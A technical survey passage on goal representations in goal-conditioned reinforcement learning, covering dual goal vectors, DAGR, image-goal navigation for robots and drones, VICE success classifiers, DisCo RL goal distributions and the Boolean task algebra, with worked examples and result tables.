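*Dual Goal Representations* describes a goal by how long it takes to reach from each state, which is one option if the trouble with a latent distance is that it compares appearances. In a corridor of four cells, the third cell is two steps from the first, one from the second, zero from itself and one from the fourth. The list (2, 1, 0, 1) describes it as a goal without referring to what it looks like.

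A realistic task has far too many states for such a list. The method therefore trains one network to turn the current state into a vector ψ(s) and another to turn the goal into a vector φ(g), so that

ψ(s) · φ(g) ≈ γ^d(s,g),

where d(s, g) is the number of steps from s to g and γ is the discount factor. The left side is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A separate policy then receives φ(g) in place of the original goal.

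Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how much an agent would gain from a perfect version of this description. In simulated mazes, where a program can compute the shortest path between any two cells, they replaced the learned goal vector with exact distances to the goal from up to 256 landmarks and left the rest of the training unchanged. The agents learned only from fixed recordings.

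The exact and learned versions performed too similarly to tell apart in six of nine comparisons. The exact version was better in two of the others and worse in one. The researchers then corrupted the exact distances in steps. In the large maze for a simulated four-legged "ant", even noise that reversed the ranking of distant goals had no statistically clear effect. Finally, they replaced the distances with random numbers, giving each cell its own fixed code with no information about its location. The success rate in that maze was 32% with random codes, 30% with exact distances and 32% with the learned vector.

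The same random codes raised success by about 40 percentage points when the researchers attached them to the agent's current position instead of to the goal. Simply adding sine and cosine functions of the agent's coordinates raised it from 32% to 84%. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty in these mazes was how the policy received its own position. The learned goal vector still added 13 points when these functions were included.

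This evidence is strong for mazes with known coordinates but weak for goal images. A random code for each cell works only if the goal's cell is already known, and with a photograph, the encoder has to identify that cell. Sakib and colleagues didn't test their position features on images, and they found no benefit in tasks where a robot handles objects.

*DAGR* (difference-aware goal representations; Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the goal vector to the agent's current state. In the usual design, the goal vector is the same whatever the state, so the policy has to infer which parts of the goal still need action. DAGR splits the state and the goal into matching pieces, measures how much each pair differs, and uses attention to give more weight to the pieces that differ more. It then adds the result to the original goal vector through adjustable gates, which start almost closed.

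Lei and colleagues added this module to the dual representation. The table gives success rates for a selection of their tasks, with the original goal, the dual vector and the dual vector plus DAGR:

| Task | Original goal | Dual | Dual with DAGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze, coordinates | 16% | 28% | 82% |
| Large humanoid maze, coordinates | 3% | 3% | 62% |
| Moving two cubes, coordinates | 35% | 60% | 35% |
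| Large ant maze, images | 26% | 40% | 52% |
| Moving one cube, images | 53% | 58% | 44% |
| Four-by-four puzzle, images | 65% | 0% | 0% |

The gains were in navigation, while performance on moving two cubes got worse. Lei and colleagues trace part of that loss to where their design rescales the vectors, and changing this recovered about 8 of the 25 lost points. On the image puzzle, both compressed versions failed completely, while a policy with the original goal solved 65%. They argue that this happened because the encoder discards the correspondence between the current image and the goal before it forms the goal vector, and a later module can't restore it.

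They also removed parts of DAGR to find the source of its gains. In the large ant maze, removing the extra weight on differences, the feature that gives the method its name, left success unchanged at 85%, while removing the gates reduced it to 60%. Sakib and colleagues also tried letting state and goal interact through attention, which raised success in that maze by 23 points but added no clear benefit once the agent's position was encoded separately. DAGR's navigation gains may likewise come partly from giving the policy better access to its current state.

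### Reaching a goal and expressing one

All of these methods aim to help an agent reach a specific goal more reliably, but they don't let the user express a more general one. Suppose a user of the three-by-three table wants red anywhere to the left of blue and supplies a picture with red top left and blue in the centre. If a better representation raises success from 28% to 82%, the agent puts both blocks in the pictured cells more often. It still moves the blue block when red is already to its left, and the other 26 acceptable arrangements still count as failures. A measure of difference counts every mismatch with the picture, including those the user doesn't mind.

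Distance lists can describe a goal broader than a single cell. In the four-cell corridor, the first cell has the list (0, 1, 2, 3) and the last has (3, 2, 1, 0). Taking the smaller number in each position gives (0, 1, 1, 0), each cell's distance to the nearer end, which correctly describes the goal "the first cell or the last". But a policy trained only on lists for single cells never trains on a combined list, and the user would still have to say which cells to include.

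### When one picture is enough

A single image is a good specification when the user wants one particular result. In image-goal navigation, the robot has to go to the place where someone took a photograph. Most details in the picture help, because the furniture, doors and corners show where that place is. The robot can't rearrange the furniture to match the picture, so it has little opportunity to pursue the wrong detail.

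Liu and colleagues built a navigation system from a robot's random wandering in 111 minutes, including an hour of recording and the training of the larger image network on a laptop. Using two hours of recording gave better results and took 193 minutes in total. Success also depended on the kind of random movement. In the furnished office, an hour of commands that changed gradually and covered the full range of speeds led to 43% success with the smaller network, compared with 15% for commands that had no connection from one moment to the next.

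They also tested whether a moving person would confuse the robots, since a photograph of an empty room doesn't match a view with someone in it. A pedestrian walked through the camera's view and blocked the path. The four-legged robot still reached its goal every time, and a wheeled robot's success rate fell only from 92% to 88%. These tests used five goals that the robots had already reached reliably, so the results show the effect of the pedestrian but not how well the robots reach harder goals.

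*End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza, 2026) extended the task to a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The policy receives the current camera image, the goal photograph and its own last command. It has no map, position sensor or speed estimate. Fifty times per second, it directly commands the total thrust and the rate of rotation about three axes. A single frame doesn't show how fast the drone is moving, so the network has a memory of earlier frames.

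Training went through four stages in simulated buildings:

1. A teacher policy learned to fly by reinforcement learning, using the exact position and speed relative to the goal.
2. A visual network learned to estimate this information from the images and commands.
3. The image-based policy learned to imitate the teacher.
4. Reinforcement learning then improved the image-based policy.

The reward came from the drone's true position and orientation in the simulator, with a small penalty for poor image alignment near the goal. The policy was therefore trained to reach the photograph's viewpoint without having to match every pixel.

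In 1,000 simulated flights through 100 buildings not used in training, the drone succeeded 82.3% of the time, up from 64.8% before the last training stage. To succeed, it had to come within 15 cm and 10 degrees of the goal viewpoint and almost stop. The best version of a classical method succeeded 74.6% of the time, even though it received depth measurements, the drone's true state and exact matches between the two images. In a second set of simulated buildings, that method did slightly better than the new policy, with 95.7% against 93%.

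The researchers then flew a real drone, without further training, in an indoor arena it had never seen. It succeeded in 84% of 25 trials, although the video link dropped about 30% of frames. On average it started 3 m from the goal, and on successful flights it stopped about 12 cm away.

In the simulated tests, the starting view and the goal photograph had to overlap by at least 20%, and the straight path between the two positions had to be clear, so the drone didn't have to search for its destination. Nascivera and colleagues leave exploration to future work. Even with exploration, the photograph would specify only one viewpoint, so a user who wanted the drone to inspect the room from any good angle would need another way to say so.

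## Many example images as one goal: distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning

A user who would accept many different results can supply several pictures, each showing one of them. Suppose the red block is in a tray in every picture, but the tray, the robot's hand and the other blocks are in different places each time. Together, the pictures indicate that the only thing that matters is whether the red block is in the tray. Averaging them would lose this information, so the methods in this section also use how much the pictures differ. With only one example, there are no differences to use, and the problem becomes ordinary goal-conditioned learning, as *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) points out.

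### Learning a success classifier

One way to use the examples is to train a classifier, a network that estimates whether a state counts as a success, and use its output as the reward. The simplest version trains the classifier once, on the user's examples and on states a random policy visited. But as the robot improves, it reaches states unlike either group. If the classifier mistakenly scores some of these highly, the robot learns to seek them out.

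Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method called VICE that keeps retraining the classifier:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
2. The program trains the classifier to tell the user's success examples from these recorded states.
3. The policy trains on a reward that is higher the more a state resembles the examples.
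4. The cycle repeats, so a state that fooled the classifier becomes a negative example in the next round.

The classifier has a fixed form,

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The program already knows π, so the network only has to learn p. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first part favours states and actions like those in the examples, and the second favours varied actions.

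Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained only once and with a true success signal, which gave a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better:

| Simulated task | Success examples | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
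| Four-legged "ant", from coordinates | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than training on the true signal on the two harder tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward, which guides the robot before it reaches the goal. But success in each task meant reaching one fixed location, so the results show that examples can replace a reward function but don't show that they can convey a broad property.

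A broad property may even be harder to learn with VICE, because VICE treats every state the policy visits as a negative example. If the robot finds an acceptable arrangement that isn't among the user's examples, VICE trains its classifier to label that arrangement a failure.

Success classifiers are still common in robotics. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used VICE with success images in a system for physical robots. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person steered the robot through each task and pressed a button at the moment of success to label the images. For some tasks the researchers also collected extra examples of the classifier's likely mistakes. These labelled failures are direct examples of what doesn't count as success, which success images alone can't provide. The survey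 *Physical AI* (2026) warns that accuracy on existing records doesn't guarantee reliability once training takes a policy into new states.

A classifier also covers only one task. *PAKT* (2026), a system for assembly tasks such as inserting a peg, trains a separate classifier for each of its four tasks because success looks so different in each. To pursue many properties, a policy would need to take the property as an input, as a goal-conditioned policy does with an image.

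### The goal as a distribution

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, give the policy a goal distribution, which assigns high probability to acceptable states. DisCo RL stands for distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning. A list of parameters ω describes the distribution, and the policy receives ω along with the current state. Its reward in state s is

log p(s; ω),

and training maximises the discounted sum of this reward over time.

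A single goal state is a distribution with all its probability at one point. If a detail doesn't matter, such as the position of the blue block, the distribution spreads its probability evenly over every value that detail could take. A distribution can also represent a set of goal states by giving each member equal probability and all other states none. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) had already argued for distributions on similar grounds, adding that they can represent an agent's uncertainty about its own goal.

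Nasiriany and colleagues claim that distributions can express any reward that depends on the state. Given a reward function r(s), define

p(s) = e^r(s) / Z,

where Z is the total of e^r(s) over all states. Then log p(s) = r(s) − log Z. Since log Z is the same in every state, it shifts all rewards equally, which doesn't change the best policy if episodes have a fixed length. It could matter if the agent were able to end an episode early, since a constant penalty at every step would make stopping attractive.

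Suppose the reward is 1 if red is left of blue and 0 otherwise. Of the 72 arrangements on the three-by-three table, 27 are acceptable and 45 are not, so Z = 27e + 45, or about 118.4. Each acceptable arrangement gets a probability of about 0.023, and each of the others gets about 0.008. The logarithms of the unrounded probabilities differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

The argument requires Z to be finite. On an infinite plane, a reward of 0 almost everywhere would contribute e⁰ = 1 at almost every point, so Z would be infinite and the distribution would not exist. The claim therefore holds for bounded rewards in a bounded space, or for rewards that fall quickly enough with distance.

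Even then, it covers distributions in general, while the policy can only receive a limited list of parameters. Nasiriany and colleagues tried three families of distributions:

- A Gaussian has a mean μ, which gives the centre of the goal, and a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much each part of the state may vary and which parts vary together.
- A Gaussian mixture combines up to four Gaussians, each with its own weight, so it can describe a goal with several separate solutions.
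- A latent-variable model puts a Gaussian on the latent vector of a variational autoencoder, with a mean and a variance for each latent number. This version works with images.

For the single Gaussian, leaving out constants, the reward is

−½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This is a weighted squared distance from the mean. RIG also scored states by their latent distance from a target, but here the examples determine the weights, so a detail that varies widely between examples counts for little.

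### Fitting a relation to three examples

The program fits the first two families by choosing the parameters that make the user's examples most probable. For a single Gaussian, the mean is the average of the examples and the covariance matrix describes their spread.

Suppose a red and a blue block lie on a line, and the user supplies three examples, written as (red position, blue position): (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5). The mean is (2, 3). Each position has a variance of 8/3, and so does the covariance between them, because the blocks always move together. The examples fit the pattern so perfectly that the matrix has no inverse, so we add 0.1 to each variance:

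Σ = [2.77, 2.67; 2.67, 2.77].

If red is a units from its mean position and blue is b units from its own, the reward works out as

−½ [(a + b)² / 10.87 + (a − b)² / 0.2].

Moving both blocks the same way changes only the first term, which has a large divisor and so costs little. Changing the gap between them affects the second term and costs far more. Four pairs score as follows:

| Red, blue | Gap | Reward |
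|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| (8, 9) | 1 | −6.6 |
| (2, 5) | 3 | −10.2 |
| (10, 11) | 1 | −11.8 |

The pair (8, 9) is well outside the range of the examples, yet it gets a higher reward than (2, 5), where red is exactly at its mean position but the gap is wrong. The Gaussian captures the relation "blue is one unit to the right of red", which no single goal image can express. But the reward is still higher for pairs near the mean, so (10, 11) gets a lower reward than (2, 5) even though only (10, 11) satisfies the relation.

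The relation in the running example, "red is left of blue", allows different gaps between red and blue. If we fit a Gaussian to the row and column numbers of all 27 acceptable arrangements on the three-by-three table, every one of them scores higher than every unacceptable arrangement. Arrangements in the middle row score highest, though the user didn't ask for that, but a threshold would still recover the goal set exactly. A Gaussian fitted the same way on a ten-by-ten grid doesn't separate the two groups. With the rows held fixed, red in column 6 and blue in column 5 scores −2.2 for the columns, while red in column 9 and blue in column 10 scores −2.9. The first arrangement scores higher despite breaking the rule, because it is nearer the average. A Gaussian's score falls in every direction from a single centre, whereas "left of" is equally true everywhere on one side of a boundary.

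The image version encodes each example as a small cloud of latent vectors, then finds the Gaussian that best covers all the clouds. This Gaussian is further restricted to a separate variance for each latent number, with no covariances. If two latent numbers were the positions of the red and blue blocks, the model would capture how far each block may move but not that they must move together. Dropping the covariances in the example above reverses the order, so (8, 9) gets −13.0 and (2, 5) gets −0.7. The model could still learn the relation if the encoder had a latent number for the gap between the blocks, but nothing in its training ensures that.

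### Relabelling a distribution

A policy that receives ω has to be trained on many values of it. DisCo RL gets these values by adapting hindsight relabelling to distributions. It uses a state that the robot reached later in the same episode as the new mean, and draws a new covariance matrix at random from those it has already used.

Suppose an episode ended with red at 6 and blue at 2. With the covariance matrix from the three examples, (6, 2) becomes the centre of a goal in which blue should be four units to the left of red. With a matrix that gives blue a very large variance, the same episode becomes practice at putting red at 6, wherever blue ends up. Relabelling can therefore change both the result to aim for, through the mean, and which parts of that result matter, through the covariance. In the experiments, relabelling both the mean and the covariance sped up learning, and relabelling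 the mean made the larger difference.

### A distribution for each step

A robot that has to put several blocks in their places can move them one at a time. A goal image for each step would specify more than the step requires, so Conditional DisCo RL, a variant of the method, uses the final arrangement to produce a goal distribution for each step.

For each step, the user supplies 30 to 50 pairs of states. One state in the pair shows the step completed, and the other shows the final arrangement of the whole task. The program fits a single Gaussian to both states together. Given a new final arrangement s_f, standard formulas then give the mean and covariance of the goal for that step:

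mean = μ₁ + Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ (s_f − μ₂)

covariance = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ Σ₂₁

The subscript 1 refers to the state after the step and 2 to the final arrangement. For the step "move the red block", the red block is in the same place in both states of every pair. If its position has a variance of 4 in each state, the covariance between the two is also 4. The new mean for red is then its position in the final arrangement, with almost no variance left. The blue block's position after this step is unrelated to its final position, so the covariance is 0. Its mean stays at the average and its variance at 4. The resulting goal is to put red in its final position and let blue be almost anywhere.

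The user still has to collect example pairs for every step before training. After that, a single final state is enough to specify a new task of the same kind.

### What the experiments tested

All of the experiments with DisCo RL took place in simulation. In the first set, the researchers gave it 30 to 50 success examples for a single task and compared it with VICE and with an "oracle" that trained on the true reward. There was one task for each family of distributions:

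- With a single Gaussian, a robot arm put a red block in a tray while ignoring three other blocks.
- With a mixture, an agent in a flat two-dimensional world moved an object to any one of four places.
- With the latent-variable model, the arm moved its hand to a fixed place, using images that contained visual distractions.

DisCo RL consistently ended closer to the goal than VICE and often matched the oracle. VICE often failed to learn at all. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest VICE had too few examples, since its creators had used hundreds or thousands. Pong adds that their version of VICE learned to reach a single state from examples but struggled with these more varied sets. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DisCo RL needs fewer examples, but not that it would outperform VICE if both had thousands.

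The tray task is the clearest test of a relation between objects. The tray started in a different place each time and was too heavy to move far within an episode, so the robot had to bring the block to wherever the tray was. But in this and every other task with several objects, the robot received the coordinates of the hand, the blocks and the tray. The only task that used images was moving the hand to a fixed place despite the distractions. The experiments therefore show that a distribution can capture a relation between known positions and, separately, that one can be fitted to 30 images, but not that DisCo RL can learn a relation between objects from images.

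The second set of experiments used Conditional DisCo RL on longer tasks. A robot arm had to move four blocks into place, a program had to assemble three shelves on a pole, and the agent in the flat world had to arrange four objects. The policy received the distribution for each step in turn, with equal time for each. Conditional DisCo RL completed clearly more steps than VICE, although VICE trained a separate policy for each step and so collected several times as much data.

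DisCo RL also did much better than hindsight experience replay, which aimed for the complete final state and used the distance to it as the reward. Pong found that the hindsight replay policies quickly learned to put the robot's hand where the goal state had it but largely neglected the blocks, the same weakness as in the puck-pushing tasks. Part of DisCo RL's advantage, however, comes from having examples of each completed step, which hindsight replay didn't have.

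### Features that the examples share by accident

Examples can show that a property is free to vary only if it differs among them. The three pairs in the worked example all have a gap of one unit, so they fit "red is left of blue" and "red is one unit left of blue" equally well. If the user meant the first, (2, 5) satisfies the goal, but the Gaussian gives it −10.2.

With only 30 to 50 examples, such coincidences are likely. To reduce them, the researchers rescaled the inverse covariance matrix so that its largest entry was 1, then set every entry below 0.25 to zero. According to Pong, this helped keep "spurious dependencies" out of the Gaussian when examples were few. This step removes weak coincidences, but not one that holds in every example, like the gap of one unit.

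Other kinds of reward learning have the same problem. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an agent that has to reach a goal cell in a world where the water stops rippling when the agent stops moving. If the agent always goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, and the learned reward may depend more on calm water than on reaching the goal. The agent could then earn the reward by stopping anywhere.

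The most direct remedy is to add examples that separate the two features. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot had to learn a feature that depended on a laptop, but a cup always stood nearby. When trained only on corrections to the robot's movements, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. After the researchers moved the laptop away from the cup, one model learned roughly the right feature. A user with a camera can do the same by changing everything that doesn't matter before taking the next picture. The user has to think of each such detail and, unless a program generates the images, arrange every scene by hand.

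### Naming the relevant details directly

A user who already knows which details matter may not need examples to convey them. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) give the policy one reference state and a query, which is a list of ones and zeros marking the parts of the state that count. For the hand and the puck, a query could mark only the puck's coordinates. The distance to the goal is then the average squared difference over those coordinates, so the hand can be anywhere.

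This version of relabelling relies on the fact that a robot that reaches a state has also reached every goal set containing it. During training, the program pairs each relabelled state with a random query, so one attempt provides practice for many goals.

Across a group of simulated manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms, this achieved an average success rate of 55.0%, compared with 24.5% for ordinary relabelling with the full state as the goal. Policies trained only for the benchmark's own success condition reached 60.6%. In simple mazes, where the state contained nothing irrelevant, all three methods scored about 47%. A single trained model could also switch between goals such as a cube's position and the gripper's pose, but requiring a cube's position and orientation together remained difficult.

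A query is like a Gaussian with unlimited variance in the unmarked coordinates, but it has no covariances, so it can require red at 2 and blue at 3 but not "blue one unit to the right of red, wherever red is". Vélez García and colleagues also work with lists of coordinates, whereas an image has no separate entry for the puck's position that a user could mark.

### Combining distributions

Unlike images, probability distributions have rules for combining them. To require both of two goals, the program can multiply their probabilities and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. Because the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the new reward is the sum of the two old ones, apart from a constant. If both distributions are Gaussian, the result is also Gaussian, and its inverse covariance matrix is the sum of the two original inverse covariance matrices.

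Multiplying the goal distributions makes it possible to take the red block's position from one picture and the blue block's from another. Suppose goal A puts red at 0 with a variance of 0.1 and blue at 2 with a variance of 100, while goal B puts blue at 4 with a variance of 0.1 and red at 2 with a variance of 100. Their product puts red at almost exactly 0 and blue at almost exactly 4, because each goal has little influence on the block it gives a high variance. If the goals conflict, the product is a compromise. For example, "red at 0" and "red at 4", with equal variances, combine into "red at 2", which satisfies neither.

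Mixing the two distributions in equal parts gives "or". The mixture has a peak at each acceptable result, so red at the left end of a row and red at the right end remain separate options. A single Gaussian fitted to examples from both ends can't represent this, because it puts its highest reward in the middle, the same mistake as averaging two latent vectors. The four-part mixture can represent it, but only while the combined goal needs no more than four parts. Joining two four-part mixtures by "and" already produces sixteen.

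These families have no similarly simple operation for "not". Subtracting a probability density from 1 doesn't generally give another density, and can give negative values. Using 1/p reverses the ranking of states, but for a Gaussian it grows without limit away from the mean, so its total over an infinite plane isn't finite. Its total over a bounded table is finite, but there it works no better than rewarding distance from an unwanted image.

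Even a valid combination is useful only if the policy can pursue it, which depends on whether training included similar values of ω. Nasiriany and colleagues tested sequences of sub-tasks, not logical combinations of distributions. Pong describes one experiment that is close to a logical combination, in which the agent had to move two objects to their places in the flat world. Each pair had its own 30 examples, so the program fitted a new distribution to the pair instead of multiplying the two it already had for the single objects.

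## Combining learned values instead of images: the Boolean task algebra

A program can combine what the agent has already learned about reaching its goals, instead of combining goal distributions. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) train an agent on a few simple tasks and then combine the learned value functions with "and", "or" and "not". The agent can pursue the combined goal without further training. This avoids the problem with averaging two policies, because the program computes the values for the combined goal before the agent chooses an action.

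### A value for every end state

The Boolean task algebra applies to tasks that end when the agent reaches one of a fixed set of end states. Suppose a room contains a purple square, a purple circle, a blue square and a blue circle, and the episode ends when the agent picks one up. The agent gets a reward of -0.1 for each step. Picking up an object gives a reward of 2 if the object is one of the task's goals and 0 if it isn't.

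In this room, an ordinary value function depends only on the nearest acceptable object. If the purple circle is two steps away, the value for the task "purple" is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. If the blue square is three steps away, the value for "square" is 1.7. Neither number contains information about the purple square, the only object that satisfies both tasks.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which keeps a separate value for every end state g. This value is the total reward for taking action a in state s and then heading for g. During training, if the agent finishes in an end state other than g, the entry for g receives a very large penalty, so each entry measures the value of reaching its own end state.

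Unlike the goal-conditioned Q(s, a, g), the extended version also depends on the task. The entry for the blue circle is high in the task "blue" and low in the task "purple". To act, the agent takes the action with the highest value across all the entries.

### "Or", "and" and "not" as arithmetic

The agent learns two base tasks, "purple" and "square". The operation for "not" also needs a universal task, which rewards every object, and an empty task, which rewards none. From the agent's starting position, the values for heading to each object are:

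| Object | Steps away | Purple | Square | Universal | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple square | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Purple circle | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Blue square | 3 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Blue circle | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For "or", the program takes the larger of the two values in each row, and for "and" it takes the smaller. For "not", it reflects the value between the universal and empty tasks:

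Q̄(not M) = Q̄(universal) + Q̄(empty) − Q̄(M).

For the purple circle, "not square" is 1.8 + (−0.2) − (−0.2) = 1.8. "Purple but not square" is then the smaller of the "purple" and "not square" values:

| Object | Purple and square | Not square | Purple but not square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple square | 1.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Purple circle | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Blue square | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
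| Blue circle | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With the goal "purple and square", the agent walks past nearer objects to reach the purple square. With "purple but not square", it picks up the purple circle.

The two base tasks distinguish all four objects, and each object can be in the goal set or out of it, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible goal sets. Combining the base tasks with "and", "or" and "not" can produce all 16, while "or" alone can produce only three. In general, K base tasks can produce up to 2^(2^K) goal sets, so a third base task would raise the limit to 256.

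These operations give exact results under four conditions:

- All tasks share the same states and actions, and each action has a single, certain result.
- The tasks differ only in how they reward the end states.
- Later rewards count in full, without a discount.
- Each end state earns one of only two possible rewards. The three operations work without this condition, but the usual laws of logic may not all hold.

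The proof relies on the fact that the best route to an end state is then the same in every task. Each value is the cost of the route plus the final reward. If the route costs G and two tasks give final rewards r₁ and r₂, then

min(G + r₁, G + r₂) = G + min(r₁, r₂).

Taking the smaller of two learned values therefore has the same effect as training on a task that gives the smaller of the two rewards. The same holds for the maximum and the reflection.

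The result maximizes total reward, which isn't always what the user wants. If the purple square were more than 22 steps away, the agent would pick up the nearby purple circle instead, because the penalty for the walk would exceed the reward for the right object. A larger reward for the right object would prevent this.

### Tests in a maze and from pixels

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a grid of four rooms, with one goal in the centre of each. The agent learned two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. It could then solve all 16 combinations, including "top or left but not both" and "neither top nor left", which led it to the bottom-right room that neither base task had rewarded. In a version with 40 goals, seven base tasks were enough, while an earlier method that only supports "or" needed 40. An extended value function takes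 more practice to learn than an ordinary one, but in their tests the difference was only a constant factor.

In the other main experiment, the agent moved around a simple video game and collected blue, beige or purple squares and circles. It received the screen as an 84-by-84 colour image, and the goals were images too. Whenever an episode ended, the program added the final screen to a collection of goals. A neural network then learned to estimate the value of each action from the current image and a goal image.

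The agent learned two base tasks, "blue" and "square", and the program combined them into "blue or square", "blue and square" and "blue or square but not both". Using the composed values, the agent reached the right objects without further training. The researchers measured average returns over 1,000 episodes but published them only as a chart. In another experiment, they scattered the objects at random and added "purple" as a third base task, and the composed policies still performed well.

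In this system, a goal image labels one entry in the value function, and the pattern of high entries represents the property. To combine "blue" and "square", the program compares two values for the same image, one as an example of something blue and one as an example of a square, so it never has to blend two images. But the system can only distinguish objects that its base tasks distinguish. "Blue" and "square" don't separate beige circles from purple ones, so combining them can produce only 16 of the 64 possible sets of the six kinds of object.

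### Tasks as sets of goals

In the table of values above, every number under "purple" also appears in the same row under "universal" or "empty". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this always happens under the four conditions (*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, 2026). The rewards along the way to an end state are the same in every task, and only two final rewards are possible, so each end state has only two possible sets of values. The original team noted this in a 2022 follow-up but gave no proof or new way to combine tasks.

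They also prove that the algebra of tasks has exactly the same structure as the algebra of subsets of goals. Each task corresponds to the set of end states it rewards. "Or" then joins two sets, "and" keeps what they share, and "not" takes everything outside a set. The program can therefore combine the sets first and look up the values afterwards. For "purple but not square":

1. "Purple" is the set {purple square, purple circle}.
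2. "Not square" is the set {purple circle, blue circle}.
3. The two sets share only the purple circle.
4. The program copies the values for the purple circle from the universal task and the values for the other three objects from the empty task.

This gives the same column as before: −0.6, 1.8, −0.3 and −0.5.

The agent now has to learn only two value functions, however many goals there are. According to Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, the original method needs value functions for the universal and empty tasks, plus enough base tasks to distinguish the goals, which makes six for 16 goals. Combining tasks is also faster because the program copies stored values instead of doing arithmetic on them.

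In grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, both methods eventually found the best policies, but the new method needed less training. In the video game with image goals, both reached a similar final score. The original method needed fewer training steps per network but had to train four networks instead of two, so the new method came close to its best performance with less total training.

*Skill Machines* (2022) extends the algebra to goals with an order by dividing a task into a series of stages, each with its own combination of "and", "or" and "not". One task in an office grid was to deliver coffee and mail in either order without breaking any decorations. Unlike a series of goal images, the formula for this task leaves the order open. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found that agents using this system learned to complete the office tasks reliably. Their set method did not affect success on these tasks,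 but it combined values faster.

### When actions have uncertain results

The exact results no longer hold if an action can lead to more than one outcome. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove this with a counterexample, which is easiest to follow with two end states, A and B. Reaching a wanted end state earns 1 and reaching an unwanted one earns 0. The agent has one choice among three actions:

| Action | Cost | Return if only A is wanted | Return if A or B is wanted |
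|---|---|---|---|
| Always leads to A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always leads to B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leads to A or B with equal chance | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The random action is best for "A or B", but the extended value function evaluates each end state separately. In the entry for A, the random action has an even chance of the large penalty for finishing in B, and in the entry for B it has the same chance of the penalty for finishing in A. Both entries therefore give it a low value, so the maximum of the two is also low. The agent instead picks one of the actions with a guaranteed outcome and earns 0.5 instead of 0.875.

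With more end states, the same construction gives each non-empty goal set its own best action. Ten end states would give 1,023 such sets. In such a world, no small collection of stored value functions can cover every combination.

In practice, the loss may be small. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested all 16 combinations in the four rooms with movements that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and the results matched or came very close to the best possible. They also relaxed the rules on rewards and end states, with little effect on most tasks.

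Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tried more extreme settings, in which up to half of all movements went wrong. When half went wrong, both methods scored clearly below the best possible, and the original method scored lower than the set method. They suspect that the original method's errors build up because every operation works on values that are already slightly wrong. "Not" is the most sensitive operation because it combines three estimates. At this error rate with 16 goals, the set method's lead averaged 0.51 when 20–40% of the base tasks in a formula were negated, and 1.34 when 60–80% were. Reaching a wanted goal earned 2. In the video game, the two methods performed almost identically, but only one of its five tasks used "not".

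### Adding goals with weights

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, developed a method in which a user really can add embedded goals together. It learns two networks from experience without any rewards. The backward network turns a state g into a vector B(g). The forward network produces a vector F(s, a, z), which describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. Training makes the inner product

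F(s, a, z) · B(g)

approximate how much time the agent will spend in g. Earlier visits count for more, and the result is relative to how common g is in the training data.

The policy's label z is also a vector, and the policy always takes the action for which F(s, a, z) · z is highest. To reach a single goal, the user sets z = B(g), so the agent maximises its time in g. For two goals, the user adds their vectors:

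F · (B(g₁) + B(g₂)) = F · B(g₁) + F · B(g₂).

The agent now gets credit for time spent in either goal and heads for the nearer one. Unlike with averaged latent vectors, it gets no credit for being at a point between the two goals.

A negative weight tells the agent to avoid a state:

z = B(target) − λ · B(forbidden).

The user has to choose λ. Suppose the direct path to the target takes 10 steps and crosses the forbidden state on the fifth, while a detour takes 14. Every step at the target gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.98. The direct path is worth about 40.9 − 0.9λ and the detour about 37.7, so the agent crosses the forbidden state when λ = 3 and takes the detour when λ = 4. In practice, λ must also correct for how often each state appears in the training data.

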